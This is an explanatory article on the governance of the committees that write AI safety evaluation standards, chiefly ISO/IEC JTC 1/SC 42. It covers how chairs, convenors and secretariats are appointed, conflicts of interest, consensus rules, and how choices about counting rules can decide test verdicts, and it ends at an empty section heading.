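# How the bodies that write AI safety evaluation standards are governed: chairs, experts, conflicts of interest and appeals

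## What these standards bodies are and why their rules matter

AI safety evaluation standards are published documents that specify how testers examine an AI system, what they measure and what their reports must contain. Committees write them, mostly within long-established standards organisations and recently also within a network of government institutes. Many committee members work for developers, the companies that build and sell advanced AI systems, and so help write the tests for their employers' products. Others come from universities, ministries, test laboratories and consumer groups. Each committee's rules affect whose judgement shapes the tests, because they set who leads the committee, who may join, when it has reached agreement and what a member who disagrees can do.

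### Evaluations, benchmarks, standards and laws

Suppose a government wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison. A tester runs an evaluation by putting 500 questions to one version of the chatbot and counting the harmful answers. If the tester publishes the questions with a scoring key so that others can run them on other systems, they become a benchmark. An evaluation standard sets out how testers should choose the questions, how often to ask each one, who or what should grade the answers, and which of these details to report. It need not name any benchmark. Standards bodies have no power to make the developer run the test or to keep the chatbot off the market, though a law can do either.

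Usage in the field is looser than this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks for a model. It acknowledges in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity.

Following a standard is voluntary, but standards can also have legal effect, because legislators use them to fill in technical detail. On the cover of a draft about AI testing, ISO/IEC (2025) told reviewers to bear in mind that national regulations may one day refer to such texts. The European Union has gone furthest. Once its Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the law, and anyone who thinks the product falls short has to show it.

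### The bodies that write them

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are federations of National Bodies, standards organisations that each represent one country. They share a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) has handled AI since 2017. SC 42 leads JTC 1's AI standards programme and guides other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their fields, such as health informatics. According to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025), 49 National Bodies take part as P-members, which must vote, and another 26 observe. At the time of the plan, the committee had more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 projects under way.

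Most of these documents cover subjects other than testing, such as terminology, data quality and how a company should manage its use of AI. The standards on testing form a series numbered ISO/IEC 42119, "Testing of AI". Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, applies an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems and uses a system's risks to choose suitable tests. ISO sells it for 159 Swiss francs, so the public has to pay to read it (ISO, 2025). Part 7 will cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its weak points. Part 8, on generative AI, is Singapore's project. SC 42 tentatively plans further parts on machine-learning systems, knowledge-engineering systems and testing tools, but the numbering is not final, and its 2025 plan assigns the number 8 to systems that continue learning after release.

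CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act and has its own working rules. The Vienna Agreement lets ISO and CEN develop a text together, and SC 42 plans a joint vote with JTC 21 on documents about AI in safety-critical equipment. Finished international standards can also be adopted in Europe. China's market regulator announced at a press conference that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI whose drafting China had led, according to a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. The headline calls it a "Chinese standard", although ISO and IEC published it. This is the regulator's account, but it suggests how much prestige countries attach to leading the drafting of a standard.

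IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association based in the United States. Individuals and companies take part in its standards work directly rather than through a National Body. It publishes AI standards under its own name, shares the software-testing series with ISO and IEC, and has a non-voting seat at SC 42. Some developers have also founded their own bodies to write documents of this kind.

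The newest of these bodies is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it a year later. The UK became its coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best practice document, the guide to automated evaluation mentioned above.

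That guide is for third-party evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the customer. It recommends that they state in advance what they want to measure and why. They should split their questions into three sets, with a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% left untouched until the final run. They should also keep full logs, report uncertainty, check automated graders against human judgement, and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off. NAAIMES leaves out red teaming, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave (as opposed to what it can do) and studies of how much a model helps a human with a task. These make up much of what people mean by "safety testing". *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the Seoul meeting by Britain's AI Security Institute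 (AISI), lists agents as a focus of the next round.

The NAAIMES document serves much the same purpose as an evaluation standard, but it makes recommendations, while a standard can set requirements. It also did not have to go through National Bodies and pass their ballots, as an ISO/IEC text must.

### From National Body to expert

The members of SC 42 are countries, represented by their National Bodies (ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and SAC for China), so a developer cannot join. Each National Body gathers companies, academics and other interested people in a committee that works out the national position. DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* shows that a DIN group called "Trustworthiness" follows the Singaporean project. BSI posted the text of the proposal on a public website with a comment form.

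One National Body serves as the committee's secretariat, running its administration and nominating the chair. For SC 42 this is ANSI, and ISO lists Wael Diab, who has led the committee from the start, as chair until the end of 2027. The chair runs the committee but has no vote. Working groups, each led by a convenor, draft the standards. When ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) last listed them, the convenors of the five main groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. The 42119 series belongs to a sixth group, Joint Working Group 2, which SC 42 shares with the subcommittee on software engineering. Both of its convenors came from BSI.

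National Bodies appoint individual experts to each working group. Liaison organisations, which are outside bodies that take part without a vote, can also appoint experts. SC 42's liaisons include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the European Commission and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The European Parliament has access at working-group level.

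As a result, experts draft the text, and National Bodies vote on it when it is largely finished. If it contains a number or a counting rule, a few experts probably chose it a year or more earlier. To change it, a National Body must notice it and have someone qualified to argue the point.

### From proposal to publication

ISO gives a code to each step in a document's life. The first two digits show the stage, and the last two show how far the work has progressed within it.

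| Code | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary | A committee studies a topic that is not yet ripe for a project |
| 10 | Proposal | P-members vote on whether to start a project |
| 20 | Preparatory | A working group writes a draft |
| 30 | Committee | National Bodies comment on the draft |
| 40 | Enquiry | National Bodies vote on a draft International Standard |
| 50 | Approval | National Bodies vote on the final draft |
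| 60 | Publication | ISO and IEC publish the document |

The majority needed for approval differs from vote to vote. Parts 2, 7 and 8 of the 42119 series are Technical Specifications, which can skip the enquiry stage. ISO and IEC use this class for subjects that are still developing or on which full agreement is not yet expected. The final vote on Part 2 opened on 9 June 2025 and closed eight weeks later, and the text was published in November.

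The earlier stages take longer. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the schedule for an amendment that adds generative AI to its terminology standard to 36 months, with publication due in October 2026, almost four years after the release of ChatGPT. Part 7, on red teaming, became an approved project in April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it at that stage in August 2026.

### Singapore's proposal for generative AI

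Part 8 is the project closest to a safety test for chatbots. Its full title is "Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI", and "quality" here includes safety. It covers systems that take text and return text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. The title excludes images and speech, and seems to exclude agents that act through other software. Part 8 will give testers definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing such a system, interpreting the results and documenting them.

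The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, gives three reasons: methods are fragmented, results from different testers are hard to compare, and industry, "including model developers", increasingly wants a common approach. It treats red teaming and benchmarking as complementary. A red teamer improvises to find new ways to make the system fail, while a benchmark compares the system with a target set beforehand. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks by prompt, which excludes data poisoning (tampering with what a model learns from) and model inversion (reconstructing its training data). For benchmarking, it relies largely on ISO/IEC 23282, another SC 42 project, which covers evaluating language-processing systems.

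Singapore presented the project internationally at SC 42's 17th plenary, which it hosted from 20 to 24 April 2026. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG announced more than 35 National Bodies and over 250 experts for the plenary, and called Part 8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Part 8 was still under development, however. Voting on the proposal had closed by 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a listing by Serbia's National Body, ISS, and DIN dates the start of work to September 2025. In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue listed the project at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, with a working draft in existence, and DIN still listed it as an approved work item in July. National Bodies had therefore not yet submitted their formal comments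 or held the final vote.

The head of IMDA, Ng Cher Pong, told the plenary that standard-setting "cannot afford to move at a glacial pace", MLex reported. His concern is reasonable, but much of the delay comes from comment rounds, which let people outside the working group object.

### Why trade law cares how a standard came about

A government that regulates AI cannot always ignore the standards these committees write. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base technical regulations on any relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard for an accepted aim, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that writes its own test instead may have to defend it in a dispute.

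This makes it important to know which documents count as international standards. The WTO keeps no list of approved bodies. In 2000 its committee on technical barriers adopted six principles for how such standards should come about:

- Transparency: the body announces its work early, makes drafts available and leaves time for comments.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination, and at every stage.
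- Impartiality and consensus: the process gives no privilege to a particular supplier, country or region, and the body tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard answers a real regulatory or market need and, where possible, sets requirements for performance and leaves design free.
- Coherence: bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting each other's work.
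- Development dimension: bodies help developing countries to take part in practice.

In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body used the principles to interpret the agreement in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. It held that the group behind the labelling rules Mexico relied on was not an international standardising body, because countries could join only by invitation. By that reasoning, a NAAIMES document would have trouble qualifying as an international standard, however good its content, unless any WTO member could join the network. JTC 21's standards are regional by design. SC 42 has the strongest claim of the four. How far the agreement applies to AI is unsettled, because it covers goods, and a model that customers query over the internet looks more like a service.

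The third principle is the most directly relevant to developers, who are suppliers in the WTO's sense. It calls only for a process that favours no supplier. It does not require disclosure of who employs a chair or an expert, or specify when such a person should stand aside. A standards body has such rules only if it writes them itself.

### How the author of a test can decide its result

The number of times a tester asks each question can decide whether a model meets a safety standard. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts, each independent of the others, and the standard allows harmful answers on at most 5% of prompts. If the tester asks each question once, about 1% of prompts produce a harmful answer and the model passes. If the tester asks each question ten times and counts the prompt as a failure when any of the ten answers is harmful, the chance that all ten are harmless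 is 0.99^10, or 90.4%. About 9.6% of prompts then count as failures, so the model fails.

| Counting rule | Prompts that count as harmful | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0% | pass |
| Any of five attempts | 4.9% | pass |
| Any of six attempts | 5.9% | fail |
| Any of ten attempts | 9.6% | fail |
| Majority of ten attempts | practically 0% | pass |

The verdict changes between the fifth and sixth attempt, although the model is the same. Both ways of counting are honest. One attempt represents an ordinary user who asks once, while ten represent someone who keeps trying, which is the kind of user misuse testers should worry about. NAAIMES notes more generally that the number of attempts affects results and that how testers combine them changes what they are measuring.

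The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the model always fails on the same 1% of prompts and never on the others, ten attempts at each prompt still give 1%. If it fails only on a tenth of the prompts, and one time in ten on each of those, ten attempts give 6.5%. Real models presumably lie somewhere in between, so a committee would want data before it set the rule, and developers hold most of that data.

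Other, less noticeable choices can also change whether a model passes. If the threshold is 10% instead of 5%, the model passes even on ten attempts. A standard must also specify how to account for chance. Suppose a tester sees one harmful answer in 100 prompts. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval is about 5.4%, which is over the 5% limit, while a one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.7%, which is under it. Few people outside the working group would notice which one the standard prescribed.

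Another is how much effort testers put into capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model tested with default settings and poorly suited prompts may look less capable than it is. NAAIMES warns of this error and of the opposite one, in which testers tune their prompts so closely to the test questions that the score overstates the model's ability. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the first error favours the developer, because testers who make little effort are likely to miss such capabilities. A standard that requires "appropriate" effort but sets no minimum lets the tester stop early.

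A standard can also entitle testers to more access than the public version of a model gives them, or leave access to negotiation with the developer. Testers who have only the public version cannot switch off its safeguards, so they cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

Testers also have to decide what to publish. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result. According to AISI's summary, it also accepts that they should withhold some details, such as test questions about biological weapons or working methods of attack. That exception is reasonable, but someone has to decide what it covers, and a developer with an embarrassing result would have a motive to interpret it broadly.

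Part 8 of the 42119 series will leave many such choices open. According to the proposal, it will be a qualitative specification that does not directly set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. There are good reasons for this, since models change faster than ISO can revise a text, the right number depends on what the test is for, and developers can learn to game a fixed procedure. But two testers could both follow the standard and reach opposite verdicts on the model in the example, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's aim of comparable results.

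None of this means that anyone has broken a rule. Excluding developers' staff would also leave few people who have run these tests at scale. In the example, the expert who argues for counting a single attempt may work for the company whose model fails when ten are counted, and may still have the better technical case. The rest of the working group can judge that case fairly only if they know who employs the expert and some of them have the knowledge and standing to object.

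## How chairs, convenors and secretariats are appointed

ISO and IEC fill the leading posts in their committees under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, now in its 21st edition (ISO/IEC, 2026). This edition replaces the separate supplements of rules that ISO, IEC and JTC 1 each had, so SC 42 now follows the same procedures as every other ISO or IEC committee.

The Directives guarantee an open call for candidates only when a committee appoints convenors. The secretariat nominates the only candidate put to the vote for chair, so the choice of secretariat affects who can become chair.

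### The secretariat

Under clause 1.9 of the Directives, the technical management board allocates the secretariat of a technical committee, such as JTC 1. The parent committee allocates the secretariat of a subcommittee, such as SC 42, unless two or more National Bodies want it, in which case the board decides. A National Body qualifies if it intends to take an active part in the committee and has adequate resources to run it.

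A National Body keeps a secretariat indefinitely as long as it does the work, and must give 12 months' notice if it wants to give it up. If a subcommittee's secretariat persistently fails in its duties, any National Body can take the matter to the parent committee, which can reallocate the secretariat if a majority of the P-members voting agree. The parent committee's secretariat then asks the subcommittee's other P-members for offers. ANSI is the secretariat of both JTC 1 and SC 42, so it would collect the offers to replace it at SC 42, but the board would choose if more than one National Body made an offer.

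Much of the secretariat's work is clerical. It sets agendas, circulates drafts, arranges for someone to deal with the comments, posts decisions within 48 hours of a meeting and sends out minutes within four weeks. It can also propose cancelling a project that is badly late or seems to lack support, but its largest power is probably the right to nominate the chair. The Directives require it to act "in a purely international capacity", which means setting aside its country's position.

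At its plenary in Vladivostok in October 2017, JTC 1 passed a single resolution that created SC 42, made the United States its secretariat and named Wael Diab as its chair, without stating how long he would serve. The resolution, reproduced in IEC (2017), also recorded that China was interested in a vice-chair's post and had offered to host the first meeting. All 18 National Bodies that took part approved it, including China, Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom. The IEC's management board had to ratify the committee and its secretariat, but the question that IEC (2017) put to the board did not mention the chair.

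A National Body that wanted a different chair would therefore have had to oppose the whole resolution or get the meeting to split it. The document contains no sign that any of them wanted a different chair.

### Nominating and approving a chair

Clause 1.8 sets out the procedure for later appointments. Twelve months before a chair's term ends, or when the post falls vacant, the central office of ISO or IEC asks the secretariat whether it will nominate someone new or propose an extension. If the secretariat has no candidate, it may, but need not, issue a 12-week call for nominations, in which candidates submit a CV and a short statement of motivation. The clause mentions a CV only for this call, so it does not guarantee that members voting on a secretariat's own candidate will see one.

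Nominations for a technical committee's chair go to the technical management board. Those for a subcommittee's chair go to the parent committee, where two thirds of the P-members voting must approve. Extensions need the same majority. A first appointment can last up to six years and an extension up to three, and nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. Many first terms are shorter than six years. ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026) shows that some of the new chairs appointed in January 2026 received three years and others six.

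Abstentions do not count in any committee vote, which can considerably reduce the number of votes needed to appoint a chair. If 12 of a parent committee's 30 P-members abstain, 18 votes remain, and 12 National Bodies are enough for the required two-thirds majority.

| P-members abstaining, of 30 | Votes cast | Votes needed | Needed votes as a share of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
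| 6 | 24 | 16 | 53% |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 40% |
| 18 | 12 | 8 | 27% |

Abstentions also reduce the number of votes needed to defeat a nominee, from 11 when everyone votes to seven when 12 members abstain. A National Body that dislikes a candidate but abstains out of politeness makes approval easier than if it had voted no. The Directives nonetheless encourage National Bodies to abstain when they have no national consensus or lack expert input on a ballot, which must often be the case when they are judging whether someone from another country would chair well.

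The P-members of JTC 1, rather than those of SC 42, vote on SC 42's chair. A National Body can belong to SC 42 without belonging to JTC 1, in which case it has no vote on who leads the AI committee. JTC 1's summary of its May 2026 plenary, *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026), lists 25 P-members as present, about half as many as SC 42 had according to its 2025 business plan. If all 25 had voted on a chair, 17 votes in favour would have been enough to approve one.

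Judging by the published resolutions, these thresholds rarely matter. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved Resolutions of the 14-18 November 2022 JTC 1 Plenary in Tokyo* (2022) contains a single, unanimously passed resolution that appoints or reappoints the chairs of six subcommittees, along with editors, convenors and liaison representatives. Presumably National Bodies raise objections privately before a name reaches the list, or they see little point in voting down a candidate when they cannot propose another. A reader could not tell which from the minutes of a plenary.

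If more than a third of those voting reject a nominee, the secretariat must propose someone else. But the secretariat still chooses the next nominee, and clause 1.8 contains no procedure for removing a chair mid-term.

The Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates for chair from other countries. JTC 1's newest subcommittee, on privacy by design for consumers, has a British secretariat and a German chair (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *04-08 November 2024, Seoul, Republic of Korea*, 2024). Subcommittees can also give their members more say than the rules require. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 43, on brain-computer interfaces, nominated its chair, Yuntao Yu of China, by its own resolution. Neither practice is compulsory, and in 2017 SC 42 had an American secretariat and an American chair.

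A committee can also have vice-chairs. The chair and the committee manager, who is the secretariat's official, propose them, and two thirds of the P-members voting must approve. They serve terms of up to three years, again with a limit of nine years in total. The Directives require vice-chairs to have substantive duties, but a vice-chair may not take over the chair's responsibilities and is not entitled to succeed the chair. The post is limited compensation for a country that does not hold the secretariat.

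### The nine-year limit and SC 42

It is unclear how the nine-year limit applies to Diab. An earlier version of ISO's page on the committee listed his term as ending at the end of 2024. The current version lists the end of 2027, so he has had a three-year extension, the longest that clause 1.8 allows at one time.

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 on 6 October 2017. Nine years from that date ended on 6 October 2026. Counted from 2018, the first full calendar year, they end in December 2026. The listed term runs about a year past either date.

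JTC 1 seems to have counted its own chair's service in calendar years. The plenary that created SC 42 also endorsed Phil Wennblom as JTC 1 chair for an initial three years (ANSI, 2017). He was still chair in May 2026, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025) names Laura Lindsay as chair for 2027–2029, after a year as chair-elect. If Wennblom started in January 2018, he will have served exactly nine years when she takes over. His predecessor, Karen Higginbottom, also served nine years, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 marks its 30th anniversary in Vladivostok*.

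That is a reason to ask how SC 42 arrived at 2027, but it does not show that anyone broke the rule. The technical management board can grant exceptions. In February 2025 it allowed ISO/TC 268, the committee on sustainable cities, one year beyond the limit, according to ISO's *TMB 決議 2025* (2025), a collection of the board's resolutions. ISO (2017) includes a resolution from January 2017 on several similar requests. SC 42 would also need one extra year if it counted in calendar years. Alternatively, JTC 1 may have counted a new committee's start-up period differently while it still had its own supplement, or ISO's page may be wrong. The page gives an end date but no start date, and it does not mention an exception.

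An extra year for the chair probably makes little difference to what SC 42 publishes. But a term limit is one of the few constraints on a chair that outsiders can check, and to check this one they need to know when the chair's years began counting toward the limit.

The selection of SC 42's next chair is about to start. If the current term does end in December 2027, the central office should ask ANSI for its intentions around the end of 2026, and ANSI could have a chair-elect in place throughout 2027. At its São Paulo plenary, JTC 1 chose chairs-elect for two other subcommittees, SC 7 (software engineering) and SC 34, who will take over in 2027, a year before SC 42's next chair would. It listed no appointment for SC 42. JTC 1 has also had a group working on succession planning, and SC 2, the subcommittee on character sets, has agreed to submit a succession plan to the plenary in November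 2026. People outside ANSI will be able to propose a candidate for SC 42 only if ANSI decides to hold an open call.

### What the selection criteria leave out

A secretariat must choose its candidate according to Annex L, which also applies to convenors and committee managers. National Bodies are responsible for making sure their candidates meet the annex's criteria.

For chairs and convenors, the annex lists an "existing role and good reputation in the sector", experience of chairing, an ability to bring people to consensus, diplomatic communication and a willingness to commit time and resources. Chairs should know the subject and the needs of the market, treat all positions equally and keep projects to their target dates. National Bodies should consider a candidate's current role, education, career, leadership experience, similar activities and languages.

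Annex L does not mention independence from an employer. It requires chairs to set aside only their national allegiance. Chairs must act in a purely international capacity, and clause 1.8 bars them from also serving as a National Body's delegate in their own committee. For example, a developer's employee who chairs SC 42 may not speak for the United States, but neither Annex L nor clause 1.8 requires that person to set aside the developer's interests. ISO and IEC have separate codes of conduct that bind everyone who takes part, so this gap in the selection criteria does not mean that a chair may do as an employer wishes.

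In one respect the criteria favour people with commercial ties. Suppose a secretariat is choosing between a developer's head of standards and a retired professor who spent a career studying how to test software. The head of standards clearly has an existing role in the sector, while the professor may have had one in the past. The developer can also pay for its employee's travel and working hours, whereas the professor would have to find the money. A serving academic or the head of a test laboratory would meet the criterion of an existing role equally well, but might still struggle to find the time and resources.

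These priorities have some merit. Annex L has to work for committees on every subject ISO and IEC cover, and a chair who knows nothing of the industry may be unable to tell a real technical objection from a delaying tactic. Manufacturers' staff also help write the rules for their own products in fields other than AI. JTC 1 endorsed a chair from Intel in 2017, and ANSI's announcement named the company. The requirement to treat all views equally offers some protection too, because members can see in a meeting whether the chair is doing so, though they are less able to judge which topics never reached the agenda.

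The criteria include no question about the candidate's employer, which seems harder to defend. A National Body could note who the employer is, conclude that the candidate was nevertheless the best available and explain why to the members who vote. It will normally know the employer, because it is asked under Annex L to consider the candidate's "current role in the sector", but the annex does not require it to tell the members.

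### Convenors

Convenors are more closely involved than the chair in drafting choices, such as how many times a tester should ask each question. Under clause 1.12.1, the committee itself appoints them for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. The convenor's National Body or liaison organisation must confirm the appointment.

Before a term ends, the committee manager must issue a call for candidates lasting at least six weeks. If there is already a candidate, the manager may combine the call with the committee's decision on that person. If another candidate then comes forward, or the committee rejects the first, a further six-week ballot follows and the candidate with the most votes wins. For example, if three candidates receive nine, eight and seven votes, the winner has the support of 37.5% of those voting. A chair needs two thirds of the vote but never runs against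 another candidate.

JTC 1 had already told committee managers to call for nominations at least six months before a convenor's term ends (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *8-12 May 2023, Paestum, Italy*, 2023). This gives National Bodies more time to find a challenger than the six-week minimum does.

SC 42 last made these appointments in October 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that four convenors were unanimously appointed for 2025–2027. One of them, Adam Leon Smith of the United Kingdom, convenes Joint Working Group 2, which is responsible for the 42119 series on testing AI. The same plenary thanked him among the existing group convenors, and his new term covers much of the period in which the group is drafting the parts on red teaming and generative AI. Each of the two subcommittees that share the group may appoint a co-convenor.

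Two of the other appointments replaced people who had led their groups since the beginning, Paul Cotton of Canada in Working Group 1 and Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan in Working Group 4. Maruyama's successor, Nobuhiro Hosokawa, is also Japanese and is among the secretaries SC 42 thanked in the same document. Long service is normal and the rules permit it. In SC 2, for instance, Michel Suignard will continue as convenor of a working group until the end of 2029, after the United States endorsed him for another term. Experience is valuable in a job that consists largely of getting specialists to agree on wording, but an open call is of limited use if nobody wants to stand against a long-serving convenor.

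The plenary thanked 12 convenors. Two came from Canada, two from Japan, and one each from China, the United States, France, Germany, Ireland, Denmark, Italy and the United Kingdom. Europe had half the posts, and none went to India, Africa or Latin America, although experts from India were editing several of the committee's documents. At least three of the 12, including Smith, also edited an SC 42 project. The committee is drawing on a fairly small pool of people with the time and backing to do this work.

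The resolutions give each person's country but never their employer. Readers can see that half the convenors were European, but need other sources to find out how many worked for developers.

A convenor's position also depends on the organisation they represent. When ANSI gave up its P-membership of ISO/TC 154, ISO's system automatically removed Jim Wilson, an ANSI expert, from his posts as convenor and co-convenor. The committee then held a ballot on reappointing him as a representative of OAGi, a liaison organisation. A National Body can therefore unseat a convenor by giving up its P-membership, even though the Directives make the committee responsible for changing convenors.

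The case also shows that a convenor does not have to be put forward by a National Body. Experts from category A liaisons, the organisations that contribute to a whole committee, may also lead working groups. In SC 42 these include Consumers International and, since October 2024, MLCommons. Either could propose a candidate when the current terms end in 2027. Category C liaisons, such as the European Parliament, take part only in a single working group and cannot provide a convenor.

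### Elections and lotteries in other bodies

Other standards organisations share the power to nominate more widely. In IEEE, the working group often elects its own chair, whom the committee above it must approve, though some committees appoint the chair themselves. An election lets the drafters choose their leader, but it also favours whoever can bring the most voters, and a large developer can afford to send more engineers than a university can. ISO and IEC avoid that problem because each country has one vote, however many experts it sends.

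The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical standards of the internet, has gone further to stop companies from gaining control of its leadership. Each year it randomly selects the ten voting members of its nominating committee from volunteers with a record of participation. No more than two may have the same primary affiliation, so a company gets at most a fifth of the votes, however many volunteers it supplies. The committee picks the senior leaders, including the area directors, and another body confirms its choices. The area directors appoint the chairs of working groups, so the lottery influences those posts only indirectly.

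ISO and IEC could not copy this directly, because their members are countries and a random draw among National Bodies would not affect who employs the candidates. They could adopt the cap on affiliations, for example by limiting how many of a committee's convenors may come from one company. The committee would first have to record convenors' employers, which SC 42's resolutions leave out.

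## How a committee decides that it has consensus

The chair of an ISO or IEC committee judges whether its members have reached consensus, and a draft International Standard normally stays in the committee until the chair finds that they have. The chair has no vote, even to break a tie. If the members split evenly, clause 1.8.2 of the Directives requires them to discuss the question further. Convenors judge consensus in working groups, with fewer written rules to guide them.

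### What a chair can do without a vote

Under clause 1.8.2, the chair runs meetings "with a view to reaching an agreement" on drafts and makes sure that everyone present understands the views expressed. Members must also get each decision in writing during the meeting so that they can confirm it there. The chair also has to "take appropriate decisions" at the committee and enquiry stages. ISO/IEC give the details of that last duty in clauses 2.5 and 2.6. The chair decides whether consensus exists, whether to skip the committee stage, whether National Bodies get eight weeks or up to 16 to comment on a draft, and what happens to a draft after an enquiry vote. In each case the chair must consult others, usually the committee manager and the project leader, who is in charge of developing one document.

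A chair can influence a standard by choosing how to sum up a discussion. Suppose seven delegations discuss how often testers should ask a chatbot each question. Two want ten attempts, one wants a single attempt, and four want the number to depend on the system's risks. The chair could say that most delegations oppose a fixed number, or that only one would accept a single attempt for every system. Both summaries are accurate, but the first points towards a clause with no number, and the second towards a minimum number of attempts for risky systems.

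The secretariat sets the agenda, but in its 2025 toolkit for chairs ISO advises them to check that it is realistic and complete. ISO also tells chairs to talk informally with delegations during breaks, and to help working groups agree by reminding them of the committee's strategic objectives. This is ordinary committee work, and a fair chair can do a lot of good with it, but little of it leaves a record that an outsider could check.

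Under clause 1.7.6, the committee can decide a question that it expects to be uncontroversial without discussion, by circulating it for four weeks and counting silence as approval. A single objection from a P-member forces a vote, so the procedure is safe as long as someone in each country reads the circulated questions.

### When opposition counts

Clause 2.5.7 takes its definition of consensus from an older ISO/IEC guide. Consensus requires general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and a process that tries to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. It does not require unanimity.

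An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone raised it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interest concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the committee has otherwise agreed. The "committee leadership" determines case by case which interests are concerned. The clause does not define the leadership, but it makes the chair responsible for judging consensus, in consultation with the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader.

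Whether a committee has consensus can depend on which groups the chair counts as interests concerned. Suppose consumer groups oppose a rule that lets testers ask each question only once, while every developer accepts it and only two National Bodies object. If the chair includes consumers, an important part of that interest is opposed. A chair who thinks mainly in terms of countries may see two objections as minor. The clause rules out neither approach. A liaison organisation such as Consumers International is in a weaker position than a National Body, because under clause 1.17.4.1 committees should not assume that a liaison's refusal to back a document is sustained opposition, though they may still decide that it is.

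Those who declare sustained opposition have a right to be heard. The leadership first assesses whether the opposition meets the definition of sustained opposition. If it does not, the leadership records it and continues with the draft. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it. The leadership may still proceed over their objections, apparently including when it concludes that meeting them would undo the agreement on the rest of the document. It must record the opposition in this case too, and the objectors can then appeal.

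The Directives are not entirely consistent about whether consensus requires resolving objections. According to clause 0.7, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", but according to clause 2.5.7, the duty to address sustained opposition does not imply a duty to resolve it successfully. An objector can therefore cite clause 0.7 against a chair who wants to move on, but the chair can cite clause 2.5.7 and probably has the stronger case, because that clause is more specific.

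If there is doubt about consensus on a revised committee draft, approval by two thirds of the P-members voting may be enough to send it to the enquiry stage. This provides a numerical test, although the clause does not entitle members to demand such a vote. A draft can therefore advance even if a third of the countries voting oppose it.

### Agreement among experts

Working groups have no such fallback. Clause 1.12.1 requires them to operate by consensus, and under clause 2.4.5 the preparatory stage continues until they reach it, but neither clause specifies who judges this. ISO's 2023 toolkit for convenors makes the convenor responsible for deciding when the group has reached consensus and for keeping discussion within limits. The current Directives are newer and take precedence over the toolkit, but the two do not conflict on this.

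The toolkit describes the difference between the two levels as "one expert = one voice" in a working group and one vote per P-member in a committee. Working groups don't vote, so an expert who disagrees has no count to dispute. A convenor who asks doubters to speak and checks whether they can accept the text will get a different picture of the group's views from one who treats silence as agreement. Experts who are new to the group or uneasy in English are probably the most likely to stay silent, and the toolkit does tell convenors to remind native speakers to speak clearly. It also recommends "strategic seating", which means placing participants to help the meeting reach its goals.

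Joint Working Group 2, which is drafting the 42119 series, has two parent committees. If the project has a committee stage, clause 1.12.7 requires both committees to reach consensus on the final committee draft. Objectors can then raise a point again after the working group's convenors have closed it.

### The arithmetic of a ballot

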